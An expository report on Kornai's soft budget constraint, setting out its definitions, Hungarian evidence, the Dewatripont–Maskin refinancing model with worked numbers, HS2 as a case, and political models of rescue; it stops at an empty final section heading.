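# Soft Budget Constraints and Overinvestment by State-Owned Enterprises

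## What a soft budget constraint is

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its deficits, so its income does not limit its spending. The term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who presented the idea in lectures in Stockholm in 1976. He used it to explain why state-owned firms in socialist countries kept spending and expanding regardless of how much they earned. Economists have since applied it to hospitals, banks, local governments and private companies in market economies.

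The problem was easy to notice in Hungary after 1968, when the government dropped most compulsory production targets and told state firms to make profits instead. Elsewhere, a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. Hungarian firms that lost money mostly stayed open because the state covered their losses, so managers who missed their profit target faced almost no risk of closure. Kornai recalled in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that an average of only 26 enterprises a year ceased activity between 1976 and 1982, many of them for non-financial reasons.

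### Budget constraints and Kornai's two tests

In textbook economics, a budget constraint limits a household's planned purchases to the money it expects to have. With two goods at prices p₁ and p₂, the quantities q₁ and q₂ must satisfy p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ ≤ m, where m is the expected money. A loan loosens the limit for a while, but repayment tightens it later. The textbook firm has no such constraint. It maximizes profit, limited only by technology. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, counts the extension of the idea to firms among Kornai's theoretical innovations. A firm under a budget constraint must plan to cover its spending from its sales, its own funds and loans that it can expect to repay.

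The words "plan" and "expect" matter here because a firm's books always balance after the event. If a firm earned 100 and spent 120, the missing 20 came from somewhere, perhaps a bank, a ministry or a supplier still waiting for payment. Balanced accounts therefore don't show whether a firm was careful or reckless. The two kinds of firm differ in how far the prospect of a deficit restrained the manager beforehand.

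Kornai proposed two tests of whether a firm's budget constraint is hard or soft in his 1979 article *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*. In the first, which concerns survival, the constraint is hard if grave financial difficulties drive the firm into bankruptcy, and soft if the state helps it out. In the second, which concerns growth, the constraint is hard if the firm can expand only as far as retained earnings and loans on ordinary terms allow, and soft if its expansion has little to do with its financial position.

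A firm can pass one test and fail the other. A government may keep a loss-making mine open to save the miners' jobs but refuse to pay for a new shaft. It may also give a profitable steelworks that is nowhere near bankruptcy money for a second furnace that the firm could not have financed from its own earnings and credit. Overinvestment mainly concerns the growth test, which is easy to overlook in discussions of bailouts.

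A firm can borrow to invest and still have a hard budget constraint. Vahabi reports an objection from the economist Szego, who argued that capitalist firms also finance investment with credit rather than prior savings, so no firm has a hard budget constraint. Vahabi replies, citing the economist Nicholas Kaldor, that the supply of creditworthy borrowers always limits bank lending. A profit-seeking lender turns away a firm that is unlikely to repay. Credit becomes a form of support when lenders supply whatever firms need, regardless of whether they are likely to repay.

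### Softness as an expectation

A budget constraint is soft when decision-makers expect to be rescued, with or without good reason, and act accordingly. In *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, Kornai (2009) says it is a mistake to equate this expectation with a bailout, which is an event. A constraint can be soft in a year when nobody receives help. It can also be soft for a manager who wrongly expects the government to step in and whose firm then goes bankrupt.

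Managers come to expect a rescue largely by seeing other firms in similar trouble get help, so each rescue makes other managers more confident that they will be rescued too. Managers may also expect help because their firm is a monopoly whose services people can't do without, or because they know the people who control the money.

Softness comes in degrees because the expectation of rescue is a judgement of probability. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, defined a constraint as softer the higher the subjective probability that outside help will cover excess spending. If a manager foresees a deficit of D and puts the chance of full rescue at p, the firm's expected loss is (1 − p)D. For a deficit of 10 million, a manager who sees no chance of help expects the firm to bear all 10 million, while one who puts the chance at 90 percent expects it to bear 1 million. The second manager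 has much less reason to economize when, say, the price of coal doubles. Kornai considered this weak response to prices one of the main problems caused by soft constraints.

By 2003, the directors of Hungary's publicly financed hospitals had grounds for putting p close to 1. Kornai's hospital study classed a hospital as in trouble when its overdue debts to suppliers exceeded 3 percent of its annual spending, and followed 42 hospitals that were in trouble in the middle of 2002. That year, 36 of them received significant outside help, which brought 19 below the 3 percent threshold and left 17 above it. None of the 42 closed or merged until 2007, when five did. General bailouts had also covered 38 institutions in 1996 and 30 in 2002, and 16 institutions benefited from both.

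Kornai takes this as a strong indication of soft budget constraints, and it probably is one. But the figures cover only actual rescues, so the expectation of rescue has to be inferred from them. A hospital that the national insurance fund chronically underpaid would fall back into debt whether or not its director expected a rescue. Not every hospital simply waited for help, either. At the end of 2003, 27 of the 42 were out of trouble through their own measures, such as cutting costs or raising revenue. Most empirical work on the subject has difficulty separating the effect of expected rescue from the effect of underfunding.

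### Rescuers and the means of rescue

Every soft budget constraint involves at least two parties, an organization with a budget and another that may support it. Kornai and the economists Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland wrote the most widely used modern statement of the theory, *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). They called the first party a "BC-organization" and the second an "S-organization"; this report calls them the funded organization and the rescuer. In their definition, a funded organization faces a hard constraint if it gets no outside support for a deficit and must shrink or close when the deficit persists. The constraint is soft if one or more rescuers stand ready to cover all or part of the deficit. They add that the syndrome is truly at work only when the funded organization can expect this support and behaves differently as a result.

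The 2003 definition begins with the rescuer's readiness to pay, while Kornai's 1986 definition begins with the manager's belief that a rescue will come. In a settled system the two match, since managers have had years to learn what the rescuer will do. They can differ after a change of government, when a ministry means to refuse help but managers have seen it give way many times before.

The state was the first rescuer that economists studied. In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of a retrospective essay from 2014, Kornai adds large banks, foundations, the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. Households and whole governments can also be rescued. In his account, the two parties are unequal because the one asking for money is at the mercy of the one that has it, and their relation resembles that of subordinate and superior more than that of buyer and seller.

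Rescue can take many forms, which Kornai, Maskin and Roland sort into three channels:

- Fiscal support includes subsidies and also tax relief, whether the state cancels a tax debt, reduces it or lets the firm pay late.
- Credit support includes loans to borrowers whom a commercial lender would refuse, fresh loans to repay old ones, and bills that suppliers have to leave unpaid.
- Indirect protection raises the firm's income without any payment from the rescuer, for instance through a tariff on competing imports or a monopoly. Where the authorities control prices, they can also raise the price of whatever the firm sells. Hungarian hospitals sometimes got their help in this way, as a higher payment per treatment.

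A fall in subsidies is weak evidence on its own that budget constraints have hardened, because other forms of support can replace them. Direct subsidies in Hungary shrank after the end of communism, but firms began to finance themselves by not paying one another. When enterprise A did not pay enterprise B for a delivery, B could not pay C, and so on. The suppliers at the end of these chains were rescuing other firms without having chosen to. By Kornai's figures, this involuntary credit equalled 132 percent of all bank credit to Hungarian enterprises in 1991.

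### What the concept leaves out

A single unforeseen rescue falls outside the definition. If the government rebuilds a sound company after a flood, the company will not have spent more in earlier years because it expected the money. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, holds that single bailouts do not generate the syndrome, which develops when firms come to expect rescue. Vahabi (2025), in *Presentation of Section 4*, likewise limits the concept to recurrent aid for firms with persistent losses. The boundary is not sharp, however, because a single rescue may be the first in a series, and other firms will have noticed it.

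A state-owned enterprise can receive an agreed payment for a public service and still have a hard budget constraint. For example, a railway may run a rural line at a loss because the government wants the line and pays for it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a set of non-binding standards from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, advises governments to fund the net cost of such obligations separately, proportionately and transparently. Suppose the government agrees to pay 20 million a year. The railway has a hard constraint if it must keep its spending within its fares plus that sum, even though it could not survive without the state. But if its spending exceeds its fares by 30 million every year and the ministry also pays the extra 10 million, the constraint is soft by that 10 million.

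Economists differ on whether to count support granted in advance. According to Vahabi, the economist Szabó counted subsidies, tax relief and cheap loans granted before the start of the financial year as "preliminary" softness, and later rescues as "incremental" softness. Schaffer thought the narrower definition, limited to later rescues, was more relevant to policy, because advice to harden budget constraints usually means letting chronic loss-makers close. Szabó's broader definition is reasonable when an advance payment simply covers last year's deficit. In that case, the timing of the payment matters less than whether its size depends on the service delivered or on the firm's losses.

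A soft budget constraint most closely resembles insurance, and Kornai once described the socialist state as an insurance company that covered its firms' losses in full. Both create moral hazard, since a policyholder who knows that the insurer will pay for all damage has little reason to avoid it. They differ in that an insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, lists the events it covers and must pay when they occur, while a rescuer usually charges nothing and has no obligation to pay. The rescuer may even have announced that it would never pay, without convincing the manager. Kornai compared this commitment problem to that of Ulysses before the Sirens.

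### Disagreements about the concept

Vahabi's main criticism concerns a more basic question than timing, namely what a budget constraint is. He distinguishes three views. The American economist Robert Clower considered it a postulate of rational planning, under which nobody except thieves and philanthropists plans to buy without planning how to pay. Kornai replied that whole economies of firms did just that, so the constraint must be an empirical fact about behaviour, present in some institutions and weak in others. In formal models built from the 1990s onwards, economists treat it as the outcome of strategic choices by self-interested firms and rescuers.

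Vahabi sides with Kornai against Clower but finds a contradiction in Kornai's work. When Kornai describes soft constraints, he reports how firms behave, but when he describes hard ones, he tacitly adds a claim about the whole economy, that it obeys Walras's law. Under that law, if every market but one is in balance, the last must be too. Clower and his co-author Axel Leijonhufvud had shown that every buyer can plan within his means while workers remain unemployed. Hard budget constraints therefore do not guarantee an efficient economy, and measuring the waste of socialist firms against a perfectly competitive market means comparing a real system with an ideal one. Vahabi prefers Kornai's other comparison, between actual socialism, with its shortages, and actual capitalism, with its unemployment.

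This criticism does not refute the definition, but it weakens the inference that a softer constraint always means a less efficient economy. Evidence on that question has to come from actual firms. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraint Reconsidered*, adds that the concept makes redistribution of income across the economy look like a matter of individual firms' behaviour. The economist Vladimir Popov objects to the term's current use against large companies that invest for the long run instead of pleasing shareholders, and against governments that run deficits. Neither use fits Kornai's definition unless somebody expects a rescue.

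### State-owned enterprises and overinvestment

A state-owned enterprise is a firm that sells goods or services and is owned or controlled by a government. Under the OECD guidelines, a state controls a firm if it holds most of the voting rights or has equivalent influence, such as the power to appoint most of the board. The guidelines normally exclude firms that a government takes over temporarily in a bankruptcy. National definitions vary. Indonesia requires the state to hold at least 51 percent of the shares directly, which excludes companies that the government controls through other companies, according to Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises*. To avoid such differences, Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas (2026) built a global dataset using a single definition. State-owned enterprises made up 126 of the world's 500 largest enterprises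 by revenue in 2023, up from 34 in 2000, according to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024*.

State ownership and a soft budget constraint are separate things. The OECD guidelines note that managers of state firms may be safe from both bankruptcy and takeover, the two threats that discipline managers in private companies. But some governments let their firms fail, and some private banks can count on rescue.

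Overinvestment is investment whose expected return to society is less than its cost, including the cost of capital, which is what the money could have earned in its best alternative use. Suppose a state firm spends 100 million on a steel mill that will bring in 6 million a year indefinitely, after wages and materials, while other projects of similar risk return 10 percent. The mill raises the country's output and earns an operating surplus every year. But at 10 percent, a permanent income of 6 million is worth only 60 million (6 ÷ 0.10), so building the mill destroys 40 million of value. Any benefits that the mill's revenue does not reflect, such as skills that its workers take to other firms, should be added to the 60 million and could make the mill worth building. The test uses what the planners could expect when they committed the money, so a project that fails only through bad luck is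 not overinvestment.

The calculation also changes once the mill is built. The 100 million has already been spent, and closing the mill would recover its liquidation value, the amount its land and machines would sell for. If that is 20 million and the mill is worth 60 million as a going concern, it is worth keeping open, even though nobody should have built it.

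## Why a rescuer cannot credibly refuse

Managers can foresee that an owner will keep a bad steel mill running once it is built, so they have little to fear from proposing one. Economists call this a commitment problem. The owner would gain by promising in advance to refuse help, but managers would not believe the promise because they know the owner will prefer to help once the money is sunk.

### Schaffer's shirking manager

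*The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship* (Schaffer, 1989) presents an early formal model of the problem, which Kornai, Maskin and Roland describe in their 2003 survey. A manager decides whether to work hard or shirk. If the manager shirks, the firm cannot deliver its output unless the centre, the planning authority above the firm, pays extra. The centre then decides whether to pay.

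Suppose the output is worth 10 to the centre and saving it costs 3. Once the manager has shirked, the centre gains 7 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it pays. The manager foresees this and shirks. If the manager had expected a refusal, the firm would have produced the same output and the centre would have kept its 3. Threatening to refuse does not help, because the manager knows that carrying out the threat would cost the centre 7.

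*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) points out that this early work did not explain why commitment should be harder in a centralized economy than in a decentralized one. A private bank with a failing borrower faces much the same choice as Schaffer's planner. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) proposes that commitment is harder for a state that can print money because it always has enough for a second payment, while a small lender may have nothing left to lend. Its model also replaces the lazy manager with one whose project is poor from the outset, and so applies the theory to investment.

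### The Dewatripont–Maskin model

In the version that Kornai, Maskin and Roland gave in 2003, events run as follows:

1. A manager has a project that is either good or poor. The manager knows which it is, but the rescuer does not. The manager decides whether to submit it.
2. The rescuer pays 1 to set the project up. The unit is arbitrary, so 1 could stand for 100 million.
3. A good project finishes and pays off. A poor project has produced nothing so far, and the rescuer now sees that it is poor.
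4. The rescuer either liquidates the poor project, selling whatever is left, or refinances it by putting in another 1. A refinanced project finishes and earns something.

Managers care about more than a project's revenue. Dewatripont and Maskin mention the perquisites of the job, the skills and reputation it brings, and any money the manager can divert. Let B be the manager's private benefit from completing a poor project, and C the manager's loss if the rescuer liquidates it, for example through wasted effort or a damaged reputation. Let R be the revenue of a completed poor project, E its benefit to outsiders such as customers, and L its liquidation value.

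It is easiest to start with the last decision and work backwards. At step 4, a state that counts everyone's gains and losses refinances the project if

R + B + E − 1 > L − C.

The set-up cost appears on neither side, because the state has spent it whatever it does next. The project was nevertheless a mistake from the start if its total value is less than the two payments together:

R + B + E < 2.

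Both conditions hold whenever the total value, R + B + E, lies between 1 + L − C and 2, a band of width 1 − L + C. The term 1 − L is the sunk cost, the share of the set-up cost that a sale would not recover. If a sale recovered everything and closure hurt nobody, the band would disappear, and the state would never want to finish a project that it should not have started. The band is wide for specialized investments such as a half-bored tunnel, which has few other uses, and narrower for assets such as lorries, which almost any haulage company can use second-hand.

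The 1995 original has no liquidation value, so a lender that stops at step 4 gets nothing back. A bank that cares only about profit therefore refinances any project it expects to return more than 1 after monitoring costs, even though the bank loses money overall unless the project returns 2. Because the range between 1 and 2 is so wide, Dewatripont and Maskin consider soft budget constraints "normal" and hard ones the thing that needs explaining.

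The manager's decision at step 1 depends on the chance of refinancing, p, which plays the same role as the probability of rescue in Kornai's definition. A manager with a poor project gains B with probability p and loses C otherwise. Submitting it is worthwhile if pB − (1 − p)C is positive, that is, if

p > C / (B + C).

Occasional rescues can be enough to attract poor projects. If a manager would gain 0.9 from finishing a project and lose 0.1 if it were closed, the manager gains on average from starting it whenever the chance of refinancing is above 10 percent.

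### A worked example

Suppose a good project returns 1.6 and gives its manager a private benefit of 0.2. A poor project, if refinanced, returns 1.3, gives its manager the same 0.2 and benefits outsiders by 0.1. If the state liquidates the poor project instead, the sale brings in 0.4 and the manager loses 0.2.

| | Good project | Poor project, refinanced | Poor project, liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|
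| Money put in | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Revenue or sale value | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Manager's benefit or loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Benefit to outsiders | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

At step 4, refinancing is worth 0.6 to the state (1.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 1) and liquidation is worth 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2), so the state refinances. The project still loses 0.4 over its whole life, but liquidation would have raised the loss to 0.8. An auditor who examined only the decision at step 4 would therefore have to approve the refinancing.

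Managers submit poor projects once the chance of refinancing exceeds 0.5, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2). This state is certain to refinance, so every manager with a poor project submits it. If 60 percent of potential projects are good, managers who expect the state to refuse submit only those, and the expected value per potential project is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When managers expect refinancing, they also submit the poor 40 percent, and the value falls by a third, to 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32.

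The damage is worse when fewer projects are good. If less than a third are good, the losses on the poor ones exceed the gains on the good ones, so a state that cannot tell them apart would do better to fund none. The soft budget constraint would then also keep good projects from being funded.

The problem arises only when the state cannot recognize poor projects at step 1 and cannot commit to liquidating them later. If it could recognize a poor project at step 1, it would turn it down, since no money is sunk yet and the project is sure to lose 0.4. If managers believed that the state would liquidate poor projects, they would not propose them, and the state would not need to recognize them.

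### Sunk costs in practice

In the model, the state finds the second payment worthwhile because it ignores the money it has already spent, as economics textbooks recommend. People often blame persistence with failing projects on the sunk-cost fallacy, the error of continuing because one has already spent so much, but the state does not make that error.

The two calculations can give very different results, as they did for High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham that the British government finances through a company called HS2 Ltd. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026) compares finishing the line with cancelling it, leaving out past spending and including the cost of cancellation. It finds that the benefits of continuing were likely to exceed 1.5 times the costs. It also calculates that if the government had known today's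 costs when it approved the line in 2020, the ratio of benefits to costs would have been 0.3 to 0.4, so the line would have cost more than twice as much as its measured benefits.

The liquidation value of HS2 is negative, because the government would have to pay to cancel it. In a letter of 15 May 2026, the chief executive of HS2 Ltd (2026) estimated that cancellation would cost £33 billion to £58 billion, and completion a further £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion. Finishing the railway could therefore cost anywhere from £11.2 billion less to £28.7 billion more than abandoning it. The company reads current law as requiring it to demolish the viaducts, fill in the tunnels and restore the land if the project is abandoned. The cancellation estimate assumes a cheaper option, which would need new legislation, of leaving structures standing and making the sites safe.

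Cancelling a project also gets more expensive as construction proceeds. HS2 Ltd estimated that making the abandoned works safe would cost 35 to 55 percent of what it had spent on civil engineering and stations, before adding an allowance for optimism. At that rate, each further pound of construction adds 35 to 55 pence to the cost of cancelling. The rescuer in the model has one chance to stop the project, but the managers of a real project can make refusal harder every month by continuing to build.

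HS2 illustrates the rescuer's choice better than the manager's. The National Audit Office's *DfT makes progress but must get reset of HS2 right this time* attributes most of the cost increases to changes of scope, inefficient delivery and an underestimate of the time needed. Inefficient delivery could be a symptom of a soft budget constraint, but none of these causes shows that anyone proposed the line expecting a rescue. The ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 does not prove overinvestment either, because that depends on what planners could have expected in 2020. The case for continuing is also sensitive to the cancellation estimate, which HS2 Ltd's chief executive warned nobody can benchmark because no Western country has cancelled a programme of this size.

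Private lenders have the same motive. A lender may offer easier terms to a firm close to default in order to recover its past loans, a practice known as evergreening. In *Do Banks Lend to Distressed Firms?*, Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez studied this using detailed records of US loans from 2014 to 2019, years without a banking crisis. They found that banks holding a larger share of a distressed firm's debt gave it relatively more credit at lower interest rates. This fits the theory, since the bank that holds most of the debt loses most if the firm fails. But the finding concerns lenders' behaviour and does not show that the firms had borrowed more, or chosen worse projects, because they expected easier terms.

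### Spillovers and "too big to fail"

In the worked example, the state prefers refinancing because it cares about the manager. If it ignored the manager's gains and losses but still counted the benefit to outsiders, refinancing and liquidation would each be worth 0.4. A bank that cares only about its own profit ignores the outsiders too, so it liquidates, because it gets 0.4 from liquidation and 0.3 from refinancing (1.3 − 1).

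Managers who expect this don't propose their poor projects, so the bank's narrow interest produces the better result, 0.48 per potential project. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude more generally that a centre that maximizes social surplus refinances even more readily than one that maximizes profit, because it counts more of the benefits of finishing a project. Maskin and Xu add that a government that cares about employment has an even stronger motive to refinance.

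Now suppose the same bank has also lent to the project's suppliers. If the project closes, the suppliers' bills go unpaid and the bank loses 0.2 on its loans to them. Liquidation is then worth only 0.2 to the bank, less than the 0.3 from refinancing, so the bank refinances, still acting only in its own interest. Any loss above 0.1 on the supplier loans would have the same effect.

The phrase "too big to fail" describes firms, especially banks, whose collapse would hurt so many others that people expect a government to prevent it. In the model's terms, the spillovers from closure outweigh what the rescuer would save by closing the firm. These spillovers often grow faster than the firm. Most employees of a 20-person workshop can look for work nearby if it shuts, but when a steelworks that employs a third of a town shuts, its workers compete for the few remaining jobs and local shops lose their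 customers. However, a medium-sized company that owes money to every bank in a region may be harder to close than a larger one without debts.

Chari and Kehoe (2016) analyse this problem for whole economies in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*. In their model, some costly bankruptcies occur even when private markets work efficiently, and the possibility of bankruptcy helps make the original contracts work. A benevolent government that cannot commit in advance to letting firms fail will bail them out to avoid these costs, and the bailouts make an otherwise efficient economy inefficient.

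In a 2009 draft, Chari and Kehoe argued that fire sales make it harder for governments than for private lenders to commit to refusing a rescue. When failing firms sell their assets in a hurry, prices fall for everyone who owns similar assets. A private creditor can ignore other people's losses, but a government that cares about the whole economy has a reason to step in to prevent them.

A firm may also deliberately make itself hard to refuse. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist can invest to lower its costs. Suppose the investment is free and would give the firm a profit of 2. Without it, the firm loses 3, but the public needs the product so much that the government would pay up to 12 to keep it in production. If the firm can bargain for half of that sum, it receives 6 and ends up with 3, which is more than the 2 it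 would earn by investing, so it chooses not to invest.

A soft budget constraint does not always increase investment. It leads managers to start bad projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, but in Segal's model a monopolist neglects a profitable investment. The monopolist's bargaining power also depends on the lack of competitors. If enough other firms could supply the product at a profit, the government would have no reason to pay the monopolist.

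### Promises, contracts and punishments

If a minister announces before step 1 that the state will liquidate every poor project, the payoffs do not change. At step 4 refinancing is still worth 0.6 and liquidation 0.2, so managers who know these figures will disregard the announcement. A signed contract has the same weakness, because the state and the manager both prefer to cancel it once the project is under way. It would bind them only if a third party had the power and a reason to object.

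Instead of closing a poor project, the state could finish it to avoid waste and threaten to fine or imprison the manager who proposed it. Dewatripont and Maskin note in a footnote that such threats may not be credible if the state needs the manager to complete the work. But where the state can easily find another manager, it can dismiss the first one and still finish the project, provided that it can distinguish a manager who hid a poor project from one who had bad luck. This possibility substantially restricts the theory, so the model applies best to specialized projects that only the people who started them know how to finish.

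Dewatripont and Maskin also consider a lender that pays managers to withdraw before it has spent anything. A manager with a poor project expects 0.2 from completing it, so a slightly higher fee would be enough. This fails in the worked example because managers of good projects also expect 0.2 and would take the fee. Even if managers of good projects had more to gain from completing them, Dewatripont and Maskin argue, the offer would attract people with hopeless ideas. The lender would normally detect and reject these ideas before spending much, but now it would be paying the people who proposed them to withdraw.

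Refusal works as a deterrent only if closure hurts the manager. Suppose the ministry finds every manager of a closed project another comfortable post, so that closure brings the manager a gain of 0.05 instead of a loss of 0.2. Managers then submit poor projects whatever they expect the state to do. A state that liquidates all the poor projects gets 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.26 per potential project, less than the 0.32 it would get by refinancing them. Here a hard budget constraint is worse than a soft one, because the state bears the cost of closure without deterring anyone.

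The theory does not depend on managers knowing the quality of their projects from the start. Dewatripont and Maskin note that it gives similar results if a project is slow because the manager made too little effort, as in Schaffer's model. The lender could then offer a reward for finishing early, but the reward might be too expensive for lending to be worthwhile. A credible threat to stop the project would have the same effect without the lender having to pay a reward.

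### What reputation could change

States deal with thousands of projects over many years, so we might expect them to close some early ones as a lesson to other managers. Maskin acknowledges that a reputation for toughness might be enough to deter poor projects. He writes that the failure of reputation is "simply assumed, rather than explained" in the models he reviews. The worked example indicates how much this gap in the theory matters.

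Suppose the state starts to liquidate poor projects while managers still expect a rescue. All of them submit projects, and the value per potential project falls to 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, half the value under refinancing. Once managers believe the new policy, the value rises to 0.48. Compared with refinancing, the state therefore loses 0.16 in each round before managers believe the policy and gains 0.16 in each round after. Ignoring interest, a state that convinces managers after one round breaks even after the next and gains from then on. If managers take ten rounds to change their minds, the state needs ten more to break even.

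Reputation should therefore work best for a rescuer that finances many similar projects, closes the poor ones publicly and expects to stay in charge. It helps little with a single enormous project, such as a national railway, because the rescuer may never finance another like it. It is also weak when the officials who would be blamed for closures expect to leave office before managers learn that poor projects will be closed.

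A rescuer may try to speed up this process by adopting formal rules. *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2020) models local governments that borrow too much because they expect transfers from a central government. They do not know what type of central government they face, and the central government cannot commit to enforcing penalties for breaking the rules. In the model, rules lower debt if the central government already has a good reputation, but increase overborrowing if its reputation is poor. A central government with a poor reputation may still adopt strict rules, because they also serve as a signal. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a strict rule on paper is weak evidence of a hard budget constraint.

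### Paternalism

Kornai's early work linked soft budget constraints to paternalism, in which the state looks after its firms as parents look after their children. Paternalism is a plausible motive for rescue but not a necessary one, since the lender in the 1995 model wants only profit, as does the bank that rescues a project to protect its loans to suppliers.

A manager's right to insist on more money can soften the budget constraint even when the bank cares nothing for the manager. In a model by the economist David Li, which Maskin summarizes, refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the manager wants it. Li associates this arrangement with socialism, where the two jointly own the capital. In the earlier example, the bank without loans to suppliers gains 0.1 by liquidating, but the manager would lose 0.4, the difference between a benefit of 0.2 and a loss of 0.2. The bank would have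 to pay the manager at least 0.4 to accept closure, which is more than it gains, so it refinances.

Paternalism is not sufficient for a soft constraint either. Suppose the state in the worked example cares as much as before, but the project stands on valuable land and would sell for 0.9. Liquidation is then worth 0.7 and refinancing 0.6, so the state closes the project. At the original sale price, it would also close a project that could earn only 0.8 after refinancing, because finishing it would be worth 0.1 and liquidating it 0.2. With the original figures, the state refinances only projects whose total value exceeds 1.2. It can therefore credibly refuse to save the worst projects, but not those worth between 1.2 and 2, which should never have been started but are worth finishing once begun. That range widens if politicians also stand to lose votes by closing projects.

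## Political reasons for rescue

A government may keep a firm open even when selling its assets would bring in more than the firm will ever earn. When a firm closes, workers lose their jobs and politicians lose some of those workers' votes. The officials who approved the firm's investments may also face awkward questions.

### Solidarity and security

Kornai (1979), in *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, traced the state's protective attitude to moral principles that he shared. Under the principle of solidarity, a socialist society helps weak firms instead of letting competition destroy them. Under the principle of security, people can count on keeping what they have, including their present jobs. Closing an inefficient factory violates both principles. Kornai called the end of unemployment an achievement of great historical importance, but he thought guaranteed survival made firms lazy.

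He illustrated the problem with two firms, G and H. Firm G earns more, perhaps because its people work better, but perhaps because it inherited better machines or the state set a generous price for its product. The workers at H see no reason to suffer for bad luck, and officials often agree. Hungarian authorities taxed away and redistributed almost two-thirds of firms' gross profits, partly to even out such differences. When world market prices rose sharply, the state budget absorbed the losses and no Hungarian firm went bankrupt.

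A firm in difficulty could either adapt its production or send delegates to plead with ministries and banks. Firms that pleaded gave up, almost voluntarily, some of the independence they had gained in the 1968 reform.

Lin and Lee (2003) argue in *Policy Burden, Moral Hazard and Soft Budget Constraint* that paternalism cannot be the root cause of soft budget constraints, because some socialist firms had hard constraints and some capitalist firms have soft ones. Solidarity may still have mattered in Hungary, but this is hard to confirm because an official who saves jobs out of sympathy makes the same payment as one who wants votes.

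### Jobs in exchange for transfers

In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) assume that politicians care only about their own advantage. In their model, a politician bargains with a manager, who also represents any private shareholders. The politician wants the firm to employ people it does not need, because those workers or their union will offer political support in return. The manager wants money from the Treasury. The Treasury takes no part in the bargaining, and neither do taxpayers, who are too disorganized to defend their interests.

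L is the number of surplus workers, w is each worker's wage, and B(L) is the political value of their jobs. T is the net cost of the deal to the Treasury, and C(T) is the political cost to the politician of getting that money. Without bribes, the politician gains B(L) − C(T) and the manager gains T − wL. Shleifer and Vishny assume that C(T) is generally smaller than T because the politician is spending other people's money.

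Suppose that 100 surplus workers cost a firm 1 million a year and that their political support is worth 0.8 million to a politician. The politician would not pay their wages personally, but can get the firm 1.1 million from the Treasury to keep them on. This means quarrels with the finance ministry, which the politician would pay 0.55 million to avoid. The politician therefore gains 0.25 million and the manager gains 0.1 million, while taxpayers pay 1.1 million for unneeded work. Shleifer and Vishny do not count the political support as a benefit to society, because the votes one politician gains are lost by another.

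Selling the firm does not necessarily end the exchange of subsidies for jobs. Suppose the manager decides how many people to hire and owns a tenth of the shares, while the state owns the rest. A subsidy of 2 million covers 1 million in surplus wages and adds 1 million to profit, of which the manager gets 0.1 million and the Treasury gets back 0.9 million. If the manager then buys the state's shares, a subsidy of 1.1 million covers the same wages and gives the manager the same 0.1 million. The subsidy has nearly halved, but the firm still has as many surplus workers and the Treasury's net cost is still 1.1 million.

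Control over hiring matters more in the model than ownership of the profits. A politician who controls hiring can make the firm take on workers until it has no profit left. Selling the shares while keeping this control makes overstaffing worse, because the politician can now use the private owners' profits to pay for surplus jobs. If managers gain control of hiring, the politician can no longer order these jobs and has to pay the firm to provide them, so overstaffing falls but transfers to the firm rise.

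A politician who can take bribes gives up some of that money for every surplus job, so the two sides settle on the same number of jobs no matter who owns or controls the firm. Ownership and control then affect only the size and direction of the bribe. Shleifer and Vishny consider limited corruption more realistic, since no court will enforce a corrupt agreement and the politician can always demand another bribe.

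### When a change of owner ends the exchange

Privatization does reduce overstaffing in the model if the public will not tolerate subsidies to rich owners, a limit Shleifer and Vishny call a "decency" constraint. Suppose the firm in the example earns 5 million before any deal, and voters would object to a subsidy that left the manager with more than 2 million. The politician could subsidize a manager with a tenth of the shares, who would end up with 0.6 million, but not one who owned the whole firm and would end up with 5.1 million. Without the subsidy, the sole owner would have no reason to keep the surplus workers.

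The limit does not protect taxpayers from loss-making firms, whose owners can take subsidies without looking rich. Shleifer and Vishny therefore advise governments to privatize potentially profitable firms first, although the conventional wisdom is to start with the worst. They also expect politicians to sell firms whose workers would not vote for them anyway. Conservative governments in Britain and France privatized state firms, whose employees they could not easily replace with their own supporters. In Greece, where governments could do so, even conservatives showed little interest in privatization.

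In some of their other cases, the exchange is more obvious. Italy's state steel company, ILVA, had plants near Naples that never produced anything and served only to put people on the payroll. In French-speaking Africa, governments often cancelled managers' incentive contracts once the managers began to lay people off. These cases show that the exchange happens, but not how common it is. *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) uses data on firms in developing countries to study similar arrangements, in which politically connected firms have to give something in return for favours.

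The model fits the definition of a soft budget constraint only loosely, because a firm paid an agreed sum for surplus jobs, like a railway paid to run a rural line, may still have to keep its spending within that sum. Lin and Lee think a related model of privatization, which Shleifer and Vishny published with Maxim Boycko in 1996, explains little about soft budget constraints because it is static. They add that some new high-technology firms have soft constraints even though they employ few people. The 1994 model also describes a single round of bargaining, but it can cover firms with few workers because the politicians in it may want something other than jobs, such as low food prices.

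### Officials who protect their own record

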